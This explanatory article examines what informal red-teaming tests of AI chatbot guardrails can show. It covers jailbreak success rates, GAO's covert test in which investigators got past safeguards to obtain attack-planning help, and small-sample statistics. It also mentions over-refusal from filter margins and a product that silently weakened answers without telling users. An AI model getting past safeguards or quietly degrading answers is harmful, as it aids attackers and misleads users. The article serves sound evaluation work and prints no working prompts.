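# Testing AI Guardrails Informally: What Small Red-Teaming Experiments Can and Cannot Show

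## What is an informal guardrail test, and what is claimed from it?

Companies add guardrails to their AI chatbots to keep them from giving harmful help, such as instructions for a weapon or code for breaking into a computer. An informal guardrail test is a small attempt to find out whether the guardrails work. A journalist, auditor, advocacy group, security firm, or curious user sends the chatbot requests it should refuse, rewords the ones it refuses, and reports which requests it answered. The test is informal because it lacks a fixed public set of requests, a procedure settled beforehand, or a validated scoring method, and often all three.

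The press often reports on small chatbot tests, some about guardrails in this strict sense and some about related topics such as politics. TechRadar's *Can top AI tools be bullied into malicious work?* covered a test in which researchers at Cybernews, a security news outlet, tried to get several leading models to produce harmful or illegal output. For Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the broadcaster and two researchers from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. All three articles went beyond recording what happened in the trials and gave a verdict on the chatbots.

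### What the guardrails consist of

Guardrails come in layers, which engineers call defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as using several independent, overlapping defences, so that when one fails the others still work.

The innermost layer is training. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. The model is also meant to answer factual, historical or preventive questions about violence, omitting operational detail where necessary. An answer that lacks the crucial steps may therefore show the guardrail working as intended, though a hurried tester could mistake it for a failure.

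The model is surrounded by filters, usually called classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read its inputs and outputs and can block either. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that attempts at jailbreaking, or getting past a model's safeguards, succeeded 86% of the time against the unguarded model and 4.4% of the time with the first version of the company's filters on. Anthropic was measuring its own product, but a gap that large means a report that someone "tested the model" is incomplete unless it specifies which filters were running.

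Filters also block harmless requests, partly by design. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company deliberately set the cybersecurity filters on its Claude Fable 5 model to catch some requests that were probably benign, as a "safety margin", and made this margin wider than at any earlier launch. The margin therefore causes some over-refusal, which is the refusal of acceptable requests.

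A log that records only "answered" or "refused" will miss responses that fall between a full answer and a block. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions "response steering", in which the system can give the model extra instructions before it replies if a filter detects possible misuse. A flagged request may also go to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the user then sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, one of its restrictions came with no such notice. Fortune (2026) reported that users could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it, so a tester at the time would have recorded that answer as "answered". After an outcry, Anthropic replaced the hidden weakening with a visible downgrade.

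The outermost layer acts on accounts. At OpenAI, automated systems flag suspicious activity, trained staff review it in context, and the company can ban the user or, where it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, notify the police. All of this can happen after the model answers, so a test that ends with the answer misses these steps. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk. Someone who sends a chatbot only harmful requests for an afternoon may therefore end up testing a stricter system than the one ordinary users get.

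### Red teaming, benchmarks and penetration tests

An informal guardrail test is red teaming on a small scale and with few rules. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses; *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes it as methodically probing a system "as an adversary would". The US military used the term as early as the 1960s for teams that modelled Soviet behaviour. Its meaning in AI is less settled. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six publicly reported exercises and a large body of research and found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria for success. A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, described AI red teaming as a structured effort, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. A reporter typing into a chat window has neither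 the controlled environment nor the collaboration, but the usual definitions are broad enough to include this kind of testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside teams can find things that a company's own testers don't, even with limited access.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, run the same way on every system. This makes results comparable but prevents testers from adapting to a particular system, as a red-teamer can by trying a different approach after a refusal.

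In computer security, a penetration test is an authorised attack on a system, with an agreed scope, rules, a standard of evidence and a report at the end. The glossary entry *Penetration testing* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes assessors trying to defeat a system's security features, typically under specific constraints. People who run informal guardrail tests also take an adversarial approach, but usually without the agreement and stages of a penetration test.

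### How an informal test runs

The tester begins by choosing base requests at their own discretion, commonly about twenty or thirty. A base request is a harmful goal, so "get instructions for X" is one base request no matter how many ways the tester phrases it.

Then the tester sends them. Each message or conversation sent in pursuit of a base request counts as one attempt. Testers often fail to record the product, the model and its version, the date, the account, and whether each request opened a new conversation. These details matter because the model can change partway through a test. In Anthropic's apps, once the fallback has moved a flagged request to a weaker model, the conversation stays with that model until the user switches back. A tester who keeps typing in the same window is then collecting results for a different model from the one named in the headline. In the developer interface,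 automatic switching is off by default, and the same request just stops.

The tester then records which requests the chatbot refused, which is easy when it declines explicitly and harder when it doesn't. TechRadar reports that in the Cybernews test, ChatGPT models often responded with "partial compliance" in the form of sociological explanations. The tester has to decide whether such answers count as refusals, preferably before seeing them.

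The tester then rewords each refused request, keeping the same goal, and tries again. In most informal tests, the tester stops as soon as a response looks like an answer. They may set a limit on the number of tries or just continue until they give up.

A person, a simple rule (such as searching the reply for stock phrases of refusal) or another AI model then decides whether each attempt succeeded. The technical literature calls this decision-maker the judge. An attempt counts as a success if it obtains what the guardrails should have withheld, so "success" here means that the guardrails failed.

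Finally, the tester publishes the results, usually as either an example, often a screenshot of the worst answer, or a figure. The figure is usually the attack success rate, which is the share of base requests for which the judge found at least one success. This rate depends on how many attempts each request was allowed, so readers need to know that number to interpret it.

### A specimen from 2024

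In *We Tested AI Censorship*, Zeff and Germain report a 2024 test for the technology site Gizmodo that is simple enough to examine in detail. The models are long out of date, but the design is still in use. Zeff and Germain wrote 20 questions on sensitive subjects (race, politics, sex, gender identity, violence) and put each to the consumer versions of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Meta AI. They asked for answers of a paragraph or less. The 100 prompts produced 81 answers and 19 refusals. Gemini refused 10 questions, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI refused 3 each, and Grok refused none. Zeff and Germain reported no retries.

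The two reporters published all the questions and answers, which many testers don't do, and said they hadn't meant the test as a conclusive study. But the same article opens by describing patterns that "suggest widespread censorship".

The 19 refusals were concentrated in three questions and one chatbot. ChatGPT, Claude, Meta AI and Gemini all refused the same three questions, which accounts for 12 of the refusals. The other seven all came from Gemini, so four of the five chatbots refused no other questions. Zeff and Germain also cited as evidence that many of the answers hedged in similar ways and that a few were nearly identical, but similarity between answers is different from refusal and would need its own measure.

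This test is also an odd example of a guardrail test because Gizmodo was looking for over-refusal, so it counted refusals against the chatbots. Two of the three questions that four chatbots refused were about stealing a car and extracting a drug. Both came from Adversa AI, a security firm that was publishing its own research that week. Someone testing guardrails would have counted those refusals in the chatbots' favor. Grok therefore looks best under Gizmodo's scoring and worst under a guardrail tester's, based on the same transcripts.

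### An invented log

The Gizmodo test reports no rewording, so it cannot show how rewording affects a result. The following example illustrates the effect with invented numbers, which are not evidence of how any real system performs.

A tester has 20 base requests that the guardrails should block. On the first attempt, the chatbot answers 4 and refuses 16. The tester rewords each refused request up to five times, stopping once the chatbot answers. The chatbot eventually answers 10 of the 16, after an average of three rewordings, and refuses every version of the other six.

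| What happened to the base request | Base requests | First attempts | Rewordings | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered on the first attempt | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Refused at first, answered after rewording | 10 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Refused every time | 6 | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 60 | 80 |

This log can yield more than one success rate, depending on the choice of numerator and denominator. Even before any rate is calculated, the log supports statements of very different strength.

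### Three kinds of claim

"On the first attempt the chatbot answered 4 of the 20 requests" is a descriptive claim. It covers only what happened in these trials, and it is true if the tester kept the log properly and the judge read the answers correctly.

"The chatbot would answer about as many of another 20 requests of the same kind" is an inferential claim. It extends the results to trials the tester did not run, with other requests, on other days or with other users. To support it, the tester needs some reason to think that the 20 requests resemble the ones they stand in for, and enough requests to keep chance from dominating the result.

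"The chatbot is unsafe" and "it is less safe than its rival" are evaluative claims. To support them, the tester also needs to explain what safety is and give a reason to think that the count in the log measures it.

The distinction comes from Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), who explain it in *Comparison requires valid measurement* with a medical analogy. Suppose that in a trial 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% of those on the standard one. As a description of those patients, the comparison is indisputable. The claim that the treatment would help patients in general is an inference, which requires at least a test of statistical significance. The claim that the treatment is superior is an evaluation, which also requires deciding whether three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and perhaps cost. Chouldechova and colleagues then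 give two methods of attacking an AI system the same scores, 0.65 and 0.40, and argue that published comparisons in the field often jump from description to evaluation.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* makes a general claim in its headline, and one of its examples is a single trial in which the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to a weaker model. When the writer repeated the question later, Fable 5 gave a normal answer, so even predicting the next result from the first would have failed. The headline may well be right, since Anthropic itself described the filters as its strongest yet. The Brookings researchers concluded that most chatbots' guardrails against politicisation "are easy to circumvent", with Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 as the exceptions. How easy that is depends on who is trying and how much effort they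 make, and naming the exceptions also ranks the chatbots.

The step from describing a test result to evaluating it can have major consequences. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of the report, it put export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place until June 30. Anthropic disputed the significance of the finding but not the description, arguing that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that interpretation, and it still trained a new filter against the technique. It also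 conceded that the industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of a bypass.

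## What does one successful attempt prove?

The Amazon researchers whose report led to the export controls on Fable 5 had found one way around its safeguards. A single verified success like this is enough to refute the claim that a system's guardrails always hold. It shows that a failure can happen but not how often, no matter how alarming the example is.

Models with very different failure rates can produce the same kind of harmful answer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* describes a 2025 test in which NBC News tried to get harmful instructions out of several OpenAI models. Two models that anyone can download, oss-20b and oss-120b, gave explicit answers to 97.2% of 250 harmful queries. GPT-5-mini failed in 49% of attempts. GPT-5 refused all 20 requests it received, though its true failure rate may not be zero. If NBC had published only one harmful answer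 from GPT-5-mini and one from oss-120b, readers could not have told which model failed more often.

One successful attempt shows that guardrails don't always hold, but AI companies don't usually claim that they do. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic told US government auditors in a 2026 letter that it designs safeguards on the assumption that any single protection can fail. A success is more informative when it took little skill, time or special access. If specialists need a month and privileged access to get a harmful answer, they have refuted only the claim that the guardrails can withstand people like them. If someone with an ordinary account gets the same answer in a day using well-known methods, the guardrails don't reliably stop even modest attackers, though stopping such attackers is much of their purpose.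 Readers can't tell which claim a success refutes without a threat model, which is a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and time they have.

### When a success counts against the guardrails

An alarming answer is a valid counterexample only if it breaks a stated rule, comes from the system people use, has a complete record, and contains harmful content that the system, not the tester, supplied.

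The rule matters because companies let their chatbots discuss dangerous subjects. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, whether a model should answer depends on the context. FedScoop reports that OpenAI wants its models to refuse when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be acceptable in another conversation. Nobody can apply OpenAI's standard to an answer without seeing the conversation around it. An answer could also help an attacker and still comply, if nothing in the conversation points to bad intent. Google cited a different sort of policy, which forbids users to generate output that enables dangerous activities. A tester who obtains such output from Gemini has broken that policy, but the policy alone doesn't establish what Gemini should have refused.

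The answer also has to come from the deployed system, with its usual filters running. OpenAI and Anthropic both eased their external safeguards when they tested each other's models in 2025, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. Some of the answers were very bad, but the tests did not directly reflect public use, where additional filters apply, as noted in Digi24's *Testul de siguranță, eșuat la unele modele de AI*, a Romanian article relaying the Guardian's coverage. Anthropic thought that many of the routes to misuse it had studied might not work against a model with external safeguards. The results are evidence about the models and can help developers improve them, but they don't refute a claim about the finished products. This distinction doesn't apply to a downloadable model such as oss-120b, which people can run on their own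 machines without OpenAI's filters.

A complete record includes the whole conversation and the details testers often omit, especially the exact model. TechRepublic notes that ChatGPT sometimes switched users from GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini after they reached a usage limit. In NBC's test, GPT-5 refused every request, while GPT-5-mini complied about half the time.

The hardest condition to check is where the harmful content came from. RAND's *Red-Teaming the Risks of Using AI in Biological Attacks* describes a 2024 experiment, using models that are now long out of date, in which several dozen researchers worked in small teams for seven weeks on plans for a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and others had only the internet. A panel of experts graded the plans, and the highest score went to a team made up entirely of people skilled in using language models. The organisers read that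 team's chat logs and found that the plan drew on published academic literature and not on information from the AI, so it would have been wrong to credit the AI based on the score alone.

Even within a single conversation, it can be unclear whether the chatbot supplied the harmful information. If a tester pastes in a dangerous paragraph and asks for clearer wording, the reply will look damning even though the chatbot changed only the style. To find out, someone has to trace each harmful detail in the final result to where it first appeared, whether in the chatbot's answers, the tester's messages, or another source.

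### GAO's covert test

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, secretly tested whether Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini would help plan an attack. GAO concluded in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) that all four produced information that could assist a malicious actor. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, had requested the report, which GAO released on 18 November.

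The test was informal in that it had no public set of requests and no validated scoring method, but the investigators were otherwise more careful than most people who test chatbots. With advice from experts, they chose two scenarios: a bombing intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. They identified the four most popular platforms from usage statistics and randomly assigned two to each scenario. They also randomly labeled the platforms A to D so that readers could not match a company to a result. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that they ran the experiment once on each platform. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) identifies the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. "The GPT-5 series" is imprecise, because two models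 in that series had performed differently for NBC.

The investigators posed as ordinary users who knew little about AI, according to Albeu's *Hetimi amerikan zbulon rrezikun* (2026), an Albanian news report. Their first questions, written in advance, produced nothing harmful. They then asked follow-up questions, and the answers became more specific.

GAO says the safeguards on all four platforms responded, with measures that included refusals, removal of information and account suspension, but its investigators got past them on every platform using common techniques. *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors couldn't determine whether these were safety measures or errors. Testers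 who keep their evidence only in the chat window could lose it in the same way.

Each platform provided usable information in less than 12 hours, although GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Kevin Walsh, the agency's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, told an interviewer that one company, which he did not name, had discussed more than 300 of the agency's prompts with it. The company said that about a third received benign answers, a third were refused, and a third were redirected towards something less harmful. Walsh thought this was "almost showing off their safeguards", FedScoop reports, but said the investigators had still obtained the information they were after.

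To check whether that information was any good, the auditors then did research, visited sites and consulted experts. Walsh told Cybernews, which ran the earlier test that TechRadar covered, that a bomb squad commander had confirmed that a device would detonate (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026). Other experts confirmed that the grid attacks would have an impact. For safety reasons, the auditors modified some checks and did not test every instruction.

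They also found mistakes, including inaccurate maps, a plan that did not account for physical barriers, and a proposed date that did not match a scheduled event. Walsh told Cybernews that the two platforms in the bombing scenario were "free of hallucinations", meaning they had not made things up. But the mistaken date almost certainly came from one of them, because GAO lists exact dates only for those two platforms. Walsh may have meant only the technical instructions.

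The GAO auditors judged the plans "largely viable" overall. They assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether an attack would succeed. GAO acknowledged that success would depend on circumstances beyond what the platforms had supplied, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

### The companies' objections

According to MeriTalk, Anthropic raised three objections that the agency accepted: the tests captured a single point in time, there were too few trials for statistical significance, and the results did not support comparisons between platforms. All three are correct, but the tests still show that each of the four products could fail in spring 2026. One successful attempt per product is enough to show this, without any comparison between them.

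One run per platform is too few to calculate a useful failure rate. Because the scenarios also differed between platforms, a more detailed plan could reflect either a weaker guardrail or an easier task.

Anthropic's objection about the missing baseline is more serious. FedScoop reports that the company criticised the agency for not measuring "uplift", the advantage a user gains from the AI over what they could manage without it. According to IBTimes UK, the agency conceded that a controlled comparison with ordinary web searches would be useful, but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its investigation.

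GAO says on its summary page that although the information wasn't new, the AI platforms turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". No group in the study planned the same attacks without a chatbot, so "weeks or months" is an estimate. The agency may well be right that chatbots save an attacker a lot of time, but the test didn't measure this. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) also quotes the agency's argument that chatbots could raise ideas that basic research would not readily surface, which the test didn't measure either.

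SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, objected to the choice of accounts. FedScoop reports that the company told the agency it varies its moderation by risk, and that the paid, US-based accounts in the test have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. The finding is therefore limited to paying US customers. But they are realistic customers to test, because anyone planning an attack in the United States could presumably pay for a subscription there.

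All four companies also said their products had improved since the spring. Google pointed out that the agency had tested earlier models, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), an Associated Press story. An OpenAI spokesperson made the same point about ChatGPT in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). SpaceXAI said it had improved every layer of its technology, including the way it configures Grok to refuse requests with hidden criminal intent, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. These claims may be true, but they come from the companies, and the test can't confirm or refute them.

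OpenAI took the requests behind 325 responses and replayed them on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It said that Astra generally refused more often and gave safer alternatives. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI ran this assessment itself and that the report contains no independent verification of it.

Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, a replay is easier to withstand than the original test. The investigators wrote their follow-up questions in response to the older model's answers. Astra would have answered differently, and they could have adapted to that too. The replay suggests that those particular messages now work less well, but it can't show that the same investigators would fail if they spent another 12 hours with the new model.

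### Who supplied the plans?

According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI also objected that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from information that came from the investigators, outside research and the agency's own analysis.

There are grounds for the complaint. According to MeriTalk, the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience. The finished plans were therefore partly the investigators' work. The scenario also supplied some of the content. In its table of results, GAO records that two platforms suggested an explosive device as the method of attack, but the investigators had already chosen a bombing as the scenario for those platforms, which therefore contributed at most the details of the method. GAO also attributes a specific location to each platform and some form of timing to three of the four. Those would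 be more substantial contributions if the transcripts confirm them.

In reply, the agency pointed OpenAI to additional information in its methodology and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. It also said it had set out to examine how people could misuse commercially available AI. Combining a chatbot's answers with other sources is realistic for that purpose, since a real attacker would do the same. But the reply doesn't show how much the guardrails let through, because a plan could be viable either because the chatbot supplied the crucial parts or because experienced investigators filled in what it had left out.

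According to FedScoop, OpenAI said that three of the ChatGPT responses fell short of its policies and that Astra refused the prompts that had produced them. The company's admission is better evidence of a guardrail failure than the viability of the assembled plan, because it concerns the model's own responses and the company's own rules, and because OpenAI had reason to find fewer violations.

If those three responses were among the 325 that OpenAI reviewed, as the press accounts suggest, then by the company's count about 0.9% of the responses broke its rules. By the investigators' count, ChatGPT failed its only test. These results are compatible because OpenAI counted responses and the investigators counted goals. An attacker may need only a few bad responses to reach a goal, although three bad responses do not necessarily add up to a complete plan.

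OpenAI's count could also be low for a reason other than bias. Its rule depends on the intent visible in the conversation. The investigators knew their own intent, but the model had only their messages. An answer the investigators regarded as part of an attack plan might therefore have been acceptable under OpenAI's rule. Determining how many of the disputed answers were of this kind would require the transcripts.

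### The withheld prompts

The agency withheld its prompts, the methods it used to bypass the safeguards, and the most dangerous parts of the answers because it worried that others would reproduce the experiments, IBTimes UK reports. Staff debated whether to release the work at all, but Walsh told Cybernews that staying quiet would have been like "putting your head in the sand". The case for withholding these details is strong, because working prompts would have been immediately useful to attackers and most readers don't need them to understand the finding.

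As a result, outsiders have to take the agency's word that the record is complete and that the harmful content came from the platforms, which are two of the conditions for a valid counterexample. They can't read the conversations to see what the investigators contributed, and they can't repeat the test. If the investigators misread an answer or gave the platforms more information than they realised, no one outside the agency can find the mistake.

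Anonymizing the platforms weakens the evidence less. The agency reported a success on all four, so the existence proof applies to Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, whichever letter each was given. But readers can't check a particular answer against the rules of the company responsible for it.

Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it could not verify the findings, according to WFTV. In its October letter, it asked for any further detail that would let it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, Scripps News reports. The agency did share its findings with companies on request, according to ABC News, and OpenAI had enough material to run its replay, but Anthropic evidently still lacked what it needed when it wrote the letter. A tester can keep prompts from the public and still disclose them privately to developers,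 and an independent laboratory could also have repeated the test under a confidentiality agreement.

### From the report to the headlines

GAO chose its most careful wording near the start of the report, where it says that its prompts produced "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor with planning and executing attacks". Here GAO mentions the prompts, describes the output as information, and claims only that it could assist someone. The agency is less careful elsewhere. FedScoop quotes it as referring to "the plans generated by AI", although GAO's own investigators had assembled them.

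The agency's conclusion also goes beyond its test. CBS News quotes the agency as saying that AI "in its current state" can potentially be dangerous and that misuse is a "growing risk". But by the time the report came out, the companies had released newer models that the investigators hadn't tested. A single round of tests also cannot show that a risk is growing, since that would take at least two comparable measurements at different times. The agency may have had other reasons for thinking so.

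Many headlines left out the investigators' part in the work. For example, the title of Grace Dille's article for the government technology site Nextgov, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (2026), attributes the plans to the platforms alone. The summary under the headline is more accurate, saying that guardrails failed to prevent federal investigators from developing the plans. CBS News wrote that the platforms had planned an attack "when asked to", which leaves out the refusals and the work of getting around them, although the article mentions both. The IBTimes UK headline was closer to the evidence, saying that the chatbots helped plan attacks "Despite Initial Safety Refusals".

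Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* (2026) reported the result as a failed test, but the agency had not set a standard for passing. If the standard was that no investigator should ever succeed, the four chatbots did fail, and every other chatbot on the market might fail too. The Scripps News headline, "Generative AI can plan attacks", correctly uses "can", because a successful attempt shows that something is possible. However, it extends the finding from four products to a whole technology and leaves out the people who did part of the planning.

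Hassan went further than any of the headlines. FedScoop reports her as saying that a terrorist would need less than 12 hours with a chatbot to obtain "a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack. The 12 hours come from the test, but the testers were professional investigators with experience and outside sources to draw on, and the agency had warned that the time could vary with the user. A terrorist might be slower, or might be faster with relevant expertise. Hassan also said that without action by Congress, a major AI-assisted attack was a question of "when – not if". To support that forecast, she would need evidence about how many people are trying, how much the chatbots help them, and how often something else stops them. The investigators measured none of these.

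Walsh made a more limited claim in the agency's video about the test, saying the results were evidence that the companies do not fully control their products, FedScoop reports. One verified success on each platform is enough to support that claim.

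## What does a run of refusals prove, and how many trials are enough?

GPT-5 refused 20 times out of 20 in the NBC News test. This doesn't show that it never fails, since a model that answers one harmful request in 20 on average still has a 36% chance of refusing 20 in a row. But the run does set an upper limit on the failure rate, which is easy to calculate.

### The limit after zero successes

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to a share p of a certain kind of request, and the trials are independent, meaning the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for the next. The chatbot refuses a single request with probability 1 − p, and n requests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of 20 refusals in a row is about 36% if p is 5%, about 5% if p is 14%, and less than one in a million if p is 50%.

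By convention, statisticians reject any failure rate that would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't reject solves the equation (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, NBC's result from 20 trials is compatible with any failure rate from zero to 13.9%, or about one request in seven.

Taking logarithms of both sides of the equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it to estimate how common a side effect could be when no patient in a trial had it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, and warns that seeing no adverse events doesn't show that a treatment never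 causes them.

| Trials, all refused | Upper limit on failure rate (95% confidence) | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

How many trials are enough depends on the failure rate the tester wants to exclude. Someone who worries about catastrophic failures may also want more than 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that, unlike the rule of three, works at confidence levels other than 95%. At 99%, 0.01 replaces 0.05 in the formula, and the upper limit on the failure rate after 20 refusals rises to 20.6%.

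Twenty refusals are still strong evidence against a high failure rate. GPT-5-mini failed in 49% of NBC's attempts, and a model with that failure rate would refuse 20 requests in a row only about once in 700,000 tests. But 20 refusals are almost useless for telling a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this by dividing the probability of a clean run, one with no failures, at the higher rate by its probability at the lower rate. For 20 requests the ratio is 0.90, so a clean run is nearly as likely at 1% as at 0.5%. For 520 requests, the size of a widely used set called AdvBench, it is 0.07, which favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. But if the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, even 520 refusals give a ratio of only 0.77. Kaur, who works at a security firm, argues on this basis that critics go too far when they dismiss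 clean results altogether, because those results can be good evidence about common failures even when they are very poor evidence about rare ones.

### Error bars for small counts

Most informal tests produce at least a few successes. In the invented log from the first section, the chatbot answered 4 of 20 requests on the first attempt and 14 of 20 by the end. A tester can put error bars on such counts with an exact binomial interval, which extends the reasoning above to results other than zero. For 4 of 20, the lower end is the failure rate at which the chatbot would have a 2.5% chance of answering four or more requests, and the upper end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of answering four or fewer. The interval is 5.7% to 43.7% for 4 of 20, and 45.7% to 88.1% for 14 of 20.

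These ranges are so wide that a 20% first-attempt failure rate from 20 requests could come from a chatbot that fails about 6% of the time or one that fails more than 40% of the time. The interval for 14 of 20 also covers more than first attempts, because that count includes requests the tester reworded.

The error bars taught in introductory statistics come from a simpler formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n). It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages over many independent trials follow a bell curve. With 20 trials and a rate near zero, the possible results bunch up against zero instead. The formula also estimates the uncertainty from the observed rate, so if the tester saw no successes, the error bars have zero width.

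| Successes | Exact 95% interval | Wilson interval | Bell-curve formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 16.8% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 0% |
| 1 of 20 | 0.1% to 24.9% | 0.9% to 23.6% | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| 4 of 20 | 5.7% to 43.7% | 8.1% to 41.6% | 2.5% to 37.5% |
| 14 of 20 | 45.7% to 88.1% | 48.1% to 85.5% | 49.9% to 90.1% |

(The exact interval for 0 of 20 ends at 16.8% and not 13.9% because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error at each end. Most statistical software reports the two-sided version.)

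In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found both faults, impossible values and false certainty, in error bars for a real benchmark of 20 questions. They also simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations in which they knew the true rate, and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. Even with 100 questions, the 95% bell-curve intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, did well at small sizes, as did a simple Bayesian method. The exact interval tends to be a little wider than necessary, which is a fairly harmless fault in a safety test. All three alternatives take a line or two of code, so a tester has little reason to use the bell-curve formula for 20 requests.

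### Eighty attempts on 20 requests

Sending each of 20 requests in four wordings gives less information than sending 80 different requests, because a chatbot that refuses one wording of a request will probably refuse the others too. Putting n = 80 into the formulas would therefore overstate the evidence from those 80 attempts.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per request and ρ measures how similar the outcomes are within a request. ρ is 0 when attempts on the same request are no more alike than attempts on different ones, and 1 when all attempts on a request have the same outcome. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 80 attempts carry about as much information as 80 / 2.5 = 32 independent ones.

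If the chatbot refused all 80 attempts, the upper limit would be 3.7% treating them as 80 independent trials, but about 8.9% treating them as 32. If ρ were 1, the limit would be 13.9%, the same as for 20 requests tried once each. Kaur cautions that putting the reduced number into the binomial formula is only an approximation and recommends a model that represents the clustering directly. The invented log also has 80 attempts on 20 requests, but the correction fits it less well because the tester tried some requests more often than others and stopped whenever one succeeded.

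The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and real values vary widely. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured ρ on two benchmarks unrelated to guardrails. It was about 0.74 among maths problems generated from the same template and about 0.04 among programming tasks from the same software project. When Qiu drew 100 maths problems from only 10 templates, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score just 51% of the time. Rewordings of one harmful request seem closer to the maths templates than to the programming tasks, but that is a guess. Repeats of an identical message usually give the same result. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single try on a small open model matched the majority of 20 repeats 92.5% of the time.

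A tester also cannot estimate ρ from a clean run, because every outcome is the same. The value has to come from earlier data. On the maths benchmark, Qiu estimated ρ from a pilot study of 15 other questions, and the widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. A tester with no earlier data can be cautious and count requests instead of attempts.

Counting is harder still when the tester adapts. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, basing each on the last reply, has run one trial. A second, independent trial would have to start again with a different person, or at least without knowledge of the first attempt. By that standard, GAO's covert test was one trial per platform, even though one company counted more than 300 prompts.

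Professional reports can also leave the unit unclear. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a model now long out of date. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response judged worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, which gives an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were bad. The rate per response is arguably more useful, since users receive responses, but readers can't calculate it.

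### Attackers don't draw at random

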